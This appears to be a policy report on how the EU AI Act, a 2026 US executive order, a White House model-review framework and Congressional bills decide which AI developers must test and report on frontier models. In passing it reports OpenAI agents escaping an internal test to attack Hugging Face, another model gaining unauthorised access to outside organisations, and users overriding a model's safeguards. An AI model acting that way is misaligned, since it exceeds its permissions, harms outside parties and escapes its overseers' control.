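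The Commission's guidelines only partly settle whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable. They count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks. This clearly covers an attack on OpenAI, but it is less clear that it covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on somebody else. If it doesn't, the incident has to involve one of the Act's listed harms to be reportable, such as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be. California officials had decided that the same attack fell below SB 53's threshold, so the EU's definition is probably broader, though neither seems to have been written with runaway agents in mind.

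On the day of the RubyGems disclosure, Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had already begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

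Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. They probably disagree because the Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. But the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and that developers must manage systemic risks from then on. If a court rejected that reading, the upper-tier duties would apply mainly after release, and a developer could lose control of an unreleased model without having to tell the AI Office.

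Press coverage of the first four months includes no report of a fine, a formal finding that a company broke the rules, or a decision on a developer's attempt to rebut the presumption. The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals and designate models since August 2025, and to impose fines since August 2026. A developer considering a rebuttal can therefore consult the guidelines, but has no published decision showing how weak a model above 10^25 must be to avoid the upper tier.

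### The argument over 10^25

Negotiators chose the threshold in December 2023 to single out the most advanced models, but by 2026 it no longer did. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that tens more models were expected to exceed it in the following months. The Commission hadn't committed to a change.

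The most common proposal is to raise the threshold to 10^26. Industry lobbyists asked for this in 2025, arguing that 10^25 would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. The change would also match the figure in the American state laws, so a developer could use nearly the same count for both.

The most detailed advice came from a study for the Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Heim is one of its four authors. The study recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly to keep it at the right level. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the study also recommends 10^26 as the new threshold. The Joint Research Centre published the study but doesn't endorse it, so the proposal isn't the Commission's.

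The Erben study rejects using a compute threshold to track a particular level of capability over time, because training methods keep getting more efficient. A threshold that moves with the frontier avoids this problem, but like other relative standards, it can let a dangerous model drop out of the upper tier.

If the threshold had been 10^26 in 2025, OpenAI and Google might have had no model in the upper tier, although they were two of the three developers with the most models above 10^25. Of the models with public compute estimates, only a few from xAI and Anthropic were above 10^26. Training runs have grown since, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably exclude fewer leading developers now. But forecasts of more than 80 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 suggest that the new threshold would soon cover far more than 20 models too.

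The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Raising it would thus exempt models from safety testing that are stronger than those that worried lawmakers in 2023. Even at 10^25, the presumption did not cover DeepSeek's R1, and a higher threshold would exclude more models like it. Hacker wanted to lower the threshold to 10^24.

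Under the change, for example, Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 operations) would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk, and Meta would no longer have to evaluate it or report serious incidents unless the Commission designated it. Meta would still have to provide technical documentation, because the model probably wouldn't qualify for the open-source exemption. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences with that kind of limit from the exemption.

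Others object to using compute as the measure. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that the threshold favours some technical approaches over others and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Joint Research Centre's collection includes a separate proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study on using a model's market reach. The Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks, but a developer giving notice before training could only forecast its model's scores.

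The Commission could combine these options. It could raise the presumption threshold to 10^26 and designate the more dangerous models below it, which would reduce the number of automatic notifications. That would work only if the AI Office could find those models itself, because providers would no longer have to notify it about models between 10^25 and 10^26. Alternatively, the Commission could keep the threshold at 10^25 and accept more rebuttals, which would preserve the notifications but leave its staff with more cases to decide.

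To change the threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, which can take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. No such act had changed the threshold by July 27, 2026, when the Digital Omnibus came into force. A change adopted in December 2026 could normally apply from March 2027 at the earliest.

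## 2025 to 2026: the White House turns to a classified test of cyber capability

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, no federal rule required AI developers to tell the government about the safety of their models. For the next sixteen months, the government relied on voluntary agreements with companies. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, keeps participation voluntary but adds a threshold. It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order selects those models by a classified test of hacking ability and contains no compute figure.

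### Testing by agreement

The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the plan's security provisions relied on chip export controls, voluntary cooperation with industry, and model testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

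OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover other leading developers or provide for telling the public about the tests.

In May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated theirs. CAISI said it would carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The tests were to focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

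These agreements needed no threshold because CAISI made them with five specific companies. They also let the government run its own tests, which the revoked order had not done. But a company could presumably withdraw, and a sixth company with an equally dangerous model had no reason to come forward.

### What prompted the order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change in White House policy largely to a new class of models that can find software flaws with extraordinary speed and precision.

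Such a model can help a bank find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, or help a criminal exploit them. Defenders therefore gain a lot from having the model first, even by a few weeks. Much of Executive Order 14409 follows from that idea. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where the government and companies can coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

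*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he had concerns about the policy. A leaked draft of that order would have given the government 90 days with each model, compared with up to 30 days in the signed order.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a procedure. The NSA is the American agency for electronic intelligence. The procedure has four steps:

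1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmarking process and compare them with a threshold.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

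The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no interval between their access and public access, so a developer could release the model to everyone the next day or months later. It also sets no minimum length for the government's access, so a single day would satisfy the wording.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order is unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, deciding whether each model passes it, or both. CAISI, which had built up the government's testing relationships, doesn't appear in the order, although its parent institute has a consulting role.

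This procedure doesn't consider training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, could become a covered frontier model if it was good enough at hacking, while one trained with 3 × 10^26 could be left out if it wasn't. Better training methods can bring a capable model below a fixed compute threshold, but they wouldn't exempt it under this procedure. However, officials can only test a model that already exists, which is why Heim and Koessler wanted compute to be checked first.

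The order also covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't meet the order's description, though CAISI could still test it under its agreements.

Because the government does the testing, a developer can't stay below the threshold by testing badly, but it can stay out of the scheme by never asking for a test. The Congressional Research Service lists that second route as a possible gap in coverage, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. The order provides no new money for this work.

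Section 3 ends by stating that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only how officials can interpret section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers.

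### The Fable ban and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company under export control law to keep all foreign nationals from using the model. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and cited reports that users could override the safeguards.

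The directive also covered Mythos and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It allowed Americans to keep using the models, but according to CFR, a foreign policy think tank, it effectively banned them for everyone because a company can't quickly separate the users of a popular product by nationality. CFR adds that the cause is disputed. Some claim the real trigger was Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

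Within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic later re-released Fable 5 with stronger security and additional classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The Commerce Department named the models in this case instead of applying a threshold. It had abandoned its compute-based export rule a year earlier, and the NSA's benchmark wasn't due until August 1. The department also acted on the reported weakness of Fable's safeguards, whereas section 3 concerns what a model can do.

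OpenAI had a milder experience two weeks later. On June 26 it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to start that way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. This all happened before the government had finished the framework meant to govern such reviews.

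### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with companies the next day. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as attendees, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

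Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. If this is right, the definition has moved away from the order, which refers only to cyber capability. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

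During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they have encouraged companies to bring models as close as possible to the planned release version. That makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but it gives the government little warning about models that companies first use internally for months. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were still in testing.

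The framework's largest known gap is its exclusion of open models. Review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall published weights, and the EU's upper tier does not exempt them. Mitchell reports that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The exemption also covers Chinese developers' downloadable models, though those developers have little reason to cooperate anyway. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

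A month later, companies were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review their models, and which models were covered, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies had sent comments on a draft, but officials wouldn't let anyone scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting, so participants had to rely on memory.

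The final document also provided no process for companies to publicly report incidents, including events like the Hugging Face attack, which California officials had judged to be outside SB 53. A White House official replied that work with industry to carry out the framework was continuing. The text was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

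### Whether the scheme is licensing in practice

The fullest case that the scheme is voluntary "in name only" is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that a sequence of steps did. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government later approved its launch. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can have it, he argues, though Congress has passed no law giving them that power.

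Companies have further reasons to take part. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter on technology and international relations, notes that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, so participation can become a commercial advantage. The scheme could instead become irrelevant because nothing forces developers to come forward, but the newsletter calls this unlikely after the action against Anthropic.

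In the order, the administration disclaims any licensing requirement and leaves developers to decide whether to participate. The disclaimer is correct as a matter of law, because a licence normally rests on a rule that forbids an activity without permission, and no federal rule forbids a company from releasing an AI model without approval.

Conner's account describes the events of June and July well. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon will interpret a government "request" differently. But the two episodes don't support the argument equally. Although the government did use compulsion against Anthropic, the company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and nobody has shown that the government imposed the ban to punish it for refusing a review. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate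 and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI delayed its launch by only twelve days. The best test of the argument would be a company that declined a review and released its model anyway, and press accounts describe no such case since August.

Critics also disagree about what is wrong with licensing. Conner would let the government temporarily restrict a dangerous model if Congress authorised it and courts could review the decision. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, objects to the restrictions themselves, warning that they could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A Senate bill would instead make government access mandatory.

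### Sharing models with foreign governments

The framework's effect on other countries became a practical question in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, would not get access to the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had reversed that decision by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

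The reversal doesn't establish what the framework permits. Axios had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare on October 13, still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved, along with which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

Britain's institute depends on companies' goodwill, but the European Commission, through its AI Office, can fine a company that refuses access to a model with systemic risk. Before that power took effect in August, Tech Brew noted that companies might not comply and that Washington could still decide who gets access to models with security implications. The EU has shown no sign of giving way. When a delegation visited Washington in the summer to discuss a technology dialogue, an EU official said that "our sovereign legislation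 is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The two systems can probably coexist in ordinary cases. A developer has to notify the Commission and later send it a model report, but neither step requires handing over the model while American officials are examining it. The systems would conflict if the AI Office asked to test a model during the 30-day review. The company would then have to choose between an American request and a European legal demand. Because the American scheme is voluntary, it would be a weak excuse for breaking EU law.

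An export ban like the one on Fable would be much harder to reconcile with EU law. Officials in Brussels are foreign nationals, so letting them test a banned model could break American law, while refusing could lead to a fine in the EU. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, treats the ban as direct evidence of the control Washington can exert over any AI company. So far, Washington hasn't shut European agencies out altogether, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has been able to test models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

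### The autumn accord and changes at CAISI

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced a further voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

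The accord covers more of a company's conduct than the June order, since its commitments on board oversight and auditing aren't limited to cyber capability. But the commitments are moral ones, with no legal penalty for breaking them. The accord also applies only to the companies named as signatories, as CAISI's agreements do, so it provides no criterion for deciding which other companies should report.

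Trump also told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that the legal definition of AI still applies, so the new name doesn't change which systems federal rules cover. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy under four officials, who report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

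CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By early November, the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of the president's offices, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News on concerns about the centre's independence. If political staff can influence the testers, companies and the public have more reason to worry that a result, good or bad, reflects a company's relations with the president.

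### The case for secrecy and its costs

The government hasn't classified everything in the scheme, and the reasons for secrecy differ from one part to another.

| Part of the scheme | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks and assessments | Classified | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" |
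| Text of the framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Officials, and invited companies, which couldn't copy it |
| Trusted partners | No public list | Officials and the developers that help choose them |

Secrecy makes the most sense for the benchmarks. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and the scores would stop measuring general hacking skill. A realistic test might also use unpatched software flaws, which publication would reveal to attackers. The case for keeping the exact threshold secret is less clear. Publishing it could help a developer aim just below it, but a number without the underlying test would reveal little about American cyber operations.

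These reasons don't apply to the framework's text. The Next Web quotes an official as saying that the text's unclassified status "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those talks may help the companies involved, but they are not a reason to withhold the text from everyone else.

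A secret test doesn't give developers the advance notice that a compute threshold does. Under the American state laws, a start-up planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations knows that it will have to file reports. It can't know whether the finished model will be a covered frontier model under the order, and it can't prepare for a test it has never seen. If it disagrees with the result, the order gives it no right of appeal, whereas a developer in the EU can submit a rebuttal and go to court. The largest companies know the officials and have read the text once. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this point about open-source developers, most of whom didn't get a preview. The framework doesn't currently apply to their models, so the immediate harm is small, but they would be at a disadvantage if the government extended it.

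On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needs the framework to write its own law. Several senators had already written to the administration for information about it, according to the Center for American Progress. To judge whether the voluntary scheme works well enough to leave alone, legislators need the text and figures on how many models the government has reviewed and what it found.

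The public can't check whether officials treat companies equally. Conner describes a government giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and withholding it from the other. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but neither the order nor anything published since would reveal it. The White House could reduce that risk without disclosing test questions by publishing the criteria for trusted partners and a list of the models it has reviewed, much as the European Commission must list models with systemic risk.

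## 2025 to 2026: what Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to decide which AI developers must report on safety, but none of the proposals is law. Some would require the kind of government testing that Executive Order 14409 leaves voluntary. Of the six proposals compared here, three start from a threshold of 10^26 operations, as the state laws do, and two start from a model's capabilities. The sixth is an outline, with bill text still to come. The sponsors disagree most about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Preemption could end the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

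| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status in December 2026 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Senate bill, not law | More than 10^26 operations |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Discussion draft | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | House bill, not law | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue and AI spending for heavier duties |
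| Secure AI Act | Warner | Senate bill, not law | Capability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Bill, not law | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Outline, with text to come | Frontier AI |

### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sets no minimum developer size, so a nonprofit that crossed the threshold would have the same duties as Google.

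The Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons, would test each system for dangers such as loss of control or use as a weapon by an adversary. The department could demand the system's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused to take part couldn't release its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did.

This is close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute to pick out models and then test those models for dangers. It would also stop developers from being the only judges of their own models, as they largely are under SB 53. But the bill requires developers only to take part in the tests and doesn't set a score they must reach, so a model that did badly could still go on sale unless Congress or another agency acted on the results.

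### The June discussion draft

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in early June 2026. It was a discussion draft, which invites comments and has no formal standing. It covered frontier AI safety, school curricula, fraud and liquid cooling for data centres.

The draft used the 10^26 threshold, but a company also needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. A laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties as a frontier developer, however powerful its model. The draft also included whistleblower protections and treated any failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident.

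The draft's most disputed clause would have restricted state regulation of AI development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so much state law.

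### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier AI part of the draft. They introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23 as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill defines a frontier model much as SB 53 does, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counting later training toward it. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained such a model or started to. Like SB 53, the bill leaves unclear whether this includes a company that pushes someone else's model over the threshold with a small amount of extra training.

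Companies with more money would have more duties. The bill adds up revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates, and a company must pass both amounts to enter a higher tier:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
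| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

This is partly the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in the Carnegie paper, though their $1 billion example was for a single year. A carmaker that spends heavily on driver assistance wouldn't qualify, because the company must also have trained a frontier model. The bill counts spending regardless of how a company classifies it for accounting or tax purposes, which removes one way of hiding it.

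The bill's revenue threshold is much lower than California's. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large frontier developer under the bill, but not under SB 53. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years could be a large frontier developer under SB 53 but remain in the bill's lowest tier. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would also remain in that tier, because it must pass both the revenue and spending tests. The revenue test seems to serve little purpose for such a company, which can plainly afford to write a safety framework.

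Officials would apply the test on the first day of each month, whereas in California a fast-growing company's duties may not begin until the next calendar year. A company would normally have 90 days to comply after qualifying.

The definition of an affiliate looks like a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court might read the clause more broadly, but a company close to a threshold would have reason to argue for the literal meaning.

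### What each tier would have to do

Each tier would also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Duty under the FRONTIER Act (a bill, not law) | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical safety incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework, which the developer must follow | No | Yes | Yes |
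| Yearly outside audit of compliance with the framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registration with the Commerce Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | No | No | Yes |

The transparency report resembles California's, and a developer would have to publish it by the time it released the model. But a developer that gives a model to a few customers in confidence for security reasons could send the report to the government first and publish it at the wider release. This exception would suit the early access for trusted partners that Executive Order 14409 encourages.

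A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would make it harder for developers to write vague frameworks, which SB 53 largely permits. Large developers would also have to register, name their main owners and pay a fee. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration, though the bill gives officials no power to refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

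The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the result.

For very large developers, the bill therefore adds an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendation, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the original.

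King, a research fellow at the technology policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this arrangement is flexible because the bill doesn't set detailed technical standards. A verifier can change its methods as models change. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it had approved models without identifying that they were unacceptably dangerous.

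The arrangement still has the weakness of other private audits, since the developer chooses and pays the verifier. The bill would require applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether they are. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where someone can prove wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the licence.

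The standard that verifiers would apply is also debatable. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer could justify a small chance of a mass-casualty attack by claiming enormous benefits from curing diseases or speeding up research. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that companies would make this judgement themselves when deciding whether to release a model. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he notes that they have a strong incentive to release risky systems. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendation, although publication would make a refusal embarrassing. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72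 hours.

### Incidents that count before anyone is hurt

The bill's list of critical safety incidents is broader than California's because it includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model even if no one is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and serious deception of the developer by its model.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to believe it had happened. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Theft of model weights would be reportable straight away, as it is in the EU.

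Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face if the models involved were above 10^26 operations. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, called the attack exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer might argue that an agent which ignores an instruction for ten minutes hasn't escaped its control. OpenAI could make this argument about its 80 or so lesser incidents.

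After the attack, another sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, sought to extend the bill beyond reporting by adding language on containing models, and he hoped the committee would consider the bill in September, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

A developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so reporting an incident ten days late could cost $10 million. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and also sue for these penalties. The June draft included whistleblower protections, but the bill has none, which ARI considers a serious omission.

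### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review them, decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

In this review, the Under Secretary is supposed to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the law passed would take about 10^24 by the first two-year deadline. Even at twofold a year, it would take 2.5 × 10^25. The Under Secretary could record this finding but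 would need Congress to lower the threshold.

The restriction is defensible because it assures start-ups that an official can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress, and because inflation and cheaper chips are reasons to raise the thresholds. However, the size tests already exempt small companies from the heavier duties. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold and can add individual models below it. The FRONTIER Act includes no equivalent power to add models, so it would not cover a very efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model was.

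### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither the state laws nor Executive Order 14409 provides this power.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go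 to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The bill covers distillation once the government has found a danger, but not in its criteria for which developers must report. The Secretary couldn't issue an order against an unrelated model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to the Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic's Fable 5. Under the bill, Anthropic would have been entitled to written reasons and a quick hearing. Officials could still use export control law by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government, but a court would then have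 to decide whether that was their real reason.

Senate negotiators working on a proposal in September wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

### Bills that start from capability

The Secure AI Act from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, instead uses capability to select models. This trigger could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, but officials would still have to decide who tests a model, at what stage and how thoroughly.

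Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would prohibit AI systems based on their capabilities, outlawing superintelligent AI and systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

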